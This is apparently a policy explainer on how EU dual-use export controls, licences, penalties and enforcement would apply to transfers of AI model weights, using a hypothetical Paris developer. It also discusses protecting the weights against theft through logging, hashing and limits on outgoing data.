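| Licence | What it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One exporter and one end user or consignee, for one or more items | Normally valid for up to two years |
| Global | One exporter and a type of item, for several end users or countries | Normally up to two years; usually requires a compliance programme |
| Large project | An individual or global licence for one specified project | Normally up to four years |
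| EU general | Any exporter that meets the published conditions | Only certain Annex I items and destinations |
| National general | Exporters based in the state that issues it | Cannot cover the most sensitive Annex I items |

An individual licence would suit a single sale to a bank in Brazil. A global licence would be more practical if the company sent retrained models to several customers every few months, because each one is a new file. To get a global licence, the company would normally need an internal compliance programme, meaning procedures for checking customers, end uses and its own transfers.

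After exporting, the company has to keep records of the item, the quantity, the recipient and, where known, the end use. It has to keep them for five years from the end of the calendar year of the export, so it would have to keep records of a January 2027 transfer until the end of 2032.

### How much general licences would allow

EU001 is the broadest general licence. In the text adopted in 2021, it covers exports of everything in Annex I, except a short list of sensitive items, to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States. A new entry for weights would fall under EU001 unless the Commission excluded it, which Article 17 allows it to do by delegated act.

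The Paris company could then send its weights to any ordinary customer in California without waiting for a decision. It would have to notify the SBDU within 30 days of first using EU001, or before first use if France required that. It could not use EU001 if it knew of a weapons-related or military use ruled out by the licence's conditions, or if the SBDU had warned it of one.

The company could already use EU001 to send the copy fine-tuned for breaking into computers to a security firm in the United States, because EU001 does not exclude entry 4D004, which probably covers that copy. A neural network built for codebreaking would need a different licence even for the United States, because EU001 excludes the codebreaking items in Annex IV.

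EU007 covers software and technology sent within a corporate group to 16 other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel and Singapore. Its conditions are much stricter:

- The recipient must be a wholly owned subsidiary or sister company, and the parent must be based in the EU or an EU001 country.
- The group may use the files only for commercial product development and may not share them with anyone else.
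- The recipient must return and delete them when the work ends or if another company buys it.
- The exporter must have a compliance programme, register, give notice 30 days before the first export and report every year.

An engineer at the company's wholly owned subsidiary in Bangalore could work on listed weights under these rules. The subsidiary could not use EU007 to run the finished model for Indian customers, since that is not product development. It is also doubtful whether the weights could be kept on a rented server in India, because they must remain under the company's complete control. EU007 excludes software related to 4D004, so the fine-tuned copy would need another licence.

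Germany has a general licence specifically for electronic transfers, which the Official Journal of the European Union lists as General Authorisation No 44, for "certain exports through electronic means". The authorisation's own lists would determine whether it covered newly listed weights and to which countries. Only exporters based in Germany can use it, and only if they do not know of an end use covered by Article 4. Global Sanctions' *Germany updates general export authorisations* (2026) reports that BAFA extended most of its general authorisations to 31 March 2027, so a user should check whether No 44 is one of them. None of France's eight general authorisations is specifically for electronic transfers.

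If weights were only on a French national list, neither EU001 nor EU007 would be available. France could issue its own general licence, as Finland has done with FI001. Without one, a sale to Canada would need an individual or global licence, although the same sale would qualify for EU001 if the weights were on the EU-wide list. The EU general licences would not cover unlisted weights subject to an Article 4 notice either.

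This makes an Annex I entry much less burdensome than it first appears, but it also weakens the control. A recipient in the United States could forward the weights to a third country without an EU licence, subject to US law. If the Paris company already knew the weights were going on to India, it could hardly treat the United States as the real destination. If it did not know, no French official would have assessed the risk beforehand. Excluding weights from EU001 would close that gap, but every routine transfer to a partner country would then need an individual or global licence, unless a national general licence covered it.

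### Deciding whether to grant a licence

Article 15 requires officials to consider all relevant factors, including international commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion. Security policy covers the EU's common rules on arms exports, which include human rights criteria.

For weights, diversion is likely to be the hardest factor to assess. A Brazilian bank, for example, might have a harmless purpose but plan to keep the model on a server that a reseller also uses. The SBDU could refuse the licence or require the bank to use a server that the reseller cannot access. That condition would address the risk without stopping the sale, provided the SBDU could check that the bank complied.

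When an authority refuses a licence, it must notify the other Member States and the Commission. Another state must consult the refusing state before licensing an "essentially identical" transaction. The consulted state normally has 10 working days to say whether the two transactions match. The second state may still grant the licence, but it must explain its decision to the others.

Two transactions match if the buyer is the same and the items have essentially identical technical characteristics. If the SBDU refused a sale, the customer might turn to a Berlin developer whose model had the same size and test scores. The weights would all differ, but the customer would gain much the same abilities. BAFA should treat the two models as essentially identical, because otherwise a refusal would never apply to another developer's model. However, BAFA would have a reason to consult the SBDU only if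 the Berlin sale needed a licence.

Licence refusals remain valid unless the authority revokes them, and it must review them every three years. That is too slow for AI, since freely available models could surpass the refused one well before the first review. The authority can also suspend or revoke a licence it has granted, which would stop the buyer from receiving future versions, but the buyer would still have the file it already received.

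### Penalties

Each Member State sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The maximums that states have reported vary enormously:

| State | Longest prison term | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| France, under its Customs Code | 5 years | Three times the value of the goods |
| Germany | 15 years, including for breaches of embargoes | €40 million for companies |
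| Ireland | 5 years | €10 million or three times the value |
| Netherlands | 6 years | €1.1 million |
| Finland | 4 years | €850,000 for companies |
| Slovakia | None reported | €650,000 |
| Cyprus | 3 years | €2,600 |

The table is only a rough guide because some of the reported information looks old. Ireland's penalties come from a 2008 act, although the same note in the Official Journal of the European Union cites a 2023 act for Ireland's other controls. France also has separate offences with longer prison terms, such as harming the nation's fundamental interests.

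Fines based on value are hard to apply to weights because a transfer may have no sale price. If the Paris company sold a copy for €5 million without a required licence, the French maximum would be €15 million. But if it sent an unlicensed backup to its own server in Norway, a court might value the weights by the cost of training, the price of a comparable sale or the negligible cost of copying, and the maximum fine would differ greatly depending on which it used.

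Penalties also depend on intent. In Germany, an individual who breaks the rules through negligence can be fined up to €500,000, and an attempted illegal export can also be punished. Losing access to simplified procedures might hurt a large developer more than a fine. An authority can bar an exporter from using EU general licences if it reasonably suspects that the exporter cannot comply with them, and Germany considers past breaches of formalities when it reviews new applications.

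The Dutch H5N1 dispute does not show how a court would punish an unlicensed electronic export, because Fouchier applied for his licence before publishing. The 2024 total of 270 infringements covers all kinds of offences, and the Regulation does not expressly require the Commission's annual report to count electronic transfers separately. A higher total can reflect better detection as well as more offences.

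### Finding an 800-gigabyte transfer

A 10-gigabit line can carry the Paris model's 800-gigabyte file in just under 11 minutes, and a 1-gigabit line can carry it in about 1 hour and 47 minutes. The separate 2-gigabyte adapter that turns the general model into a hacking tool takes 1.6 seconds on the faster line.

An exporter shipping listed goods must show customs its licence, and a Member State can hold the goods for 10 working days, or up to 30 in exceptional cases, while the authorities consult each other. An electronic transfer involves no customs declaration, so officials have no comparable chance to stop it.

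Authorities therefore depend mainly on what companies record. Article 28 requires Member States to let officials gather information on any order or transaction involving dual-use items, and their powers may include entering a company's premises. An inspector at the Paris company could compare three things:

1. The licences and general authorisations the company holds
2. Its contracts, invoices and payments from foreign customers
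3. Its logs of who opened or copied the weights, and where the files went

A secret sale would be easier to find than a secret copy, because the buyer's payment can leave a record. An unlicensed backup to a company's own server abroad may leave a trace only in the company's logs. The company should keep these logs where the engineers who handle the weights cannot edit them.

A file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, would help an inspector check which model the company sent. The company could give the SBDU the hash of the licensed file, and an inspector could compare it with the hash in the transfer log. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a match is strong evidence that the files are identical. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that the company sent a different model, because saving the same model in another format also changes the hash.

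Companies can also limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. Suppose the online service sends 10 million answers a day, each about 4 kilobytes long, for a total of 40 gigabytes. With a daily limit of 50 gigabytes, someone hiding the weights in the remaining 10 gigabytes would need 80 days to extract all 800 gigabytes, or 20 days if they first compressed the model to 200 gigabytes. The limit would not prevent theft of the adapter, which would fit into one day's spare capacity, or stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive.

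Officials also need information from outside the company. Intelligence about a buyer may reveal a planned sale, and a former employee may report a past one. Member States can exchange details of suspicious buyers and unauthorised exports through a confidential enforcement network. These methods work better against a known weapons programme than against a small company that nobody is monitoring.

Companies also make honest mistakes. Bitkom's *Reform der Exportkontrolle digitaler Technologien* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls for a binding legal definition of cloud computing to reduce uncertainty about licensing. Bitkom, a digital industry association, has an obvious interest in clearer and lighter rules, but the definition would also help enforcement, because inspectors can hardly expect accurate records of exports that a company did not recognise as exports.

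### Theft by an outsider

A licence requirement does not stop a hacker from copying the weights, and under BAFA's approach the theft is not an export by the company. Refusing a licence may give a determined buyer a stronger reason to steal the weights.

Licensing can still reduce the risk by making security a condition of export. The SBDU could require a foreign customer to encrypt the stored weights, restrict who can open them, limit outgoing data and report any break-in quickly. Each licensed copy gives thieves another target. If the company sent its weights to five customers, the model might be only as safe as the least secure of six sites, including the company's own.

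Such conditions would apply only if the company needed an individual or global licence. EU001 contains no security requirements. EU007 requires complete control over the files but has no rules on how to protect them. A developer that kept its weights in Paris and sold only online access might never apply for a licence, even if its own servers were the easiest target.

Security rules for those servers have to come from other law. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Paris model is above the Act's compute threshold, so it is presumed to pose such a risk. Unless the company rebuts that presumption, it must protect the weights even if it never exports them.
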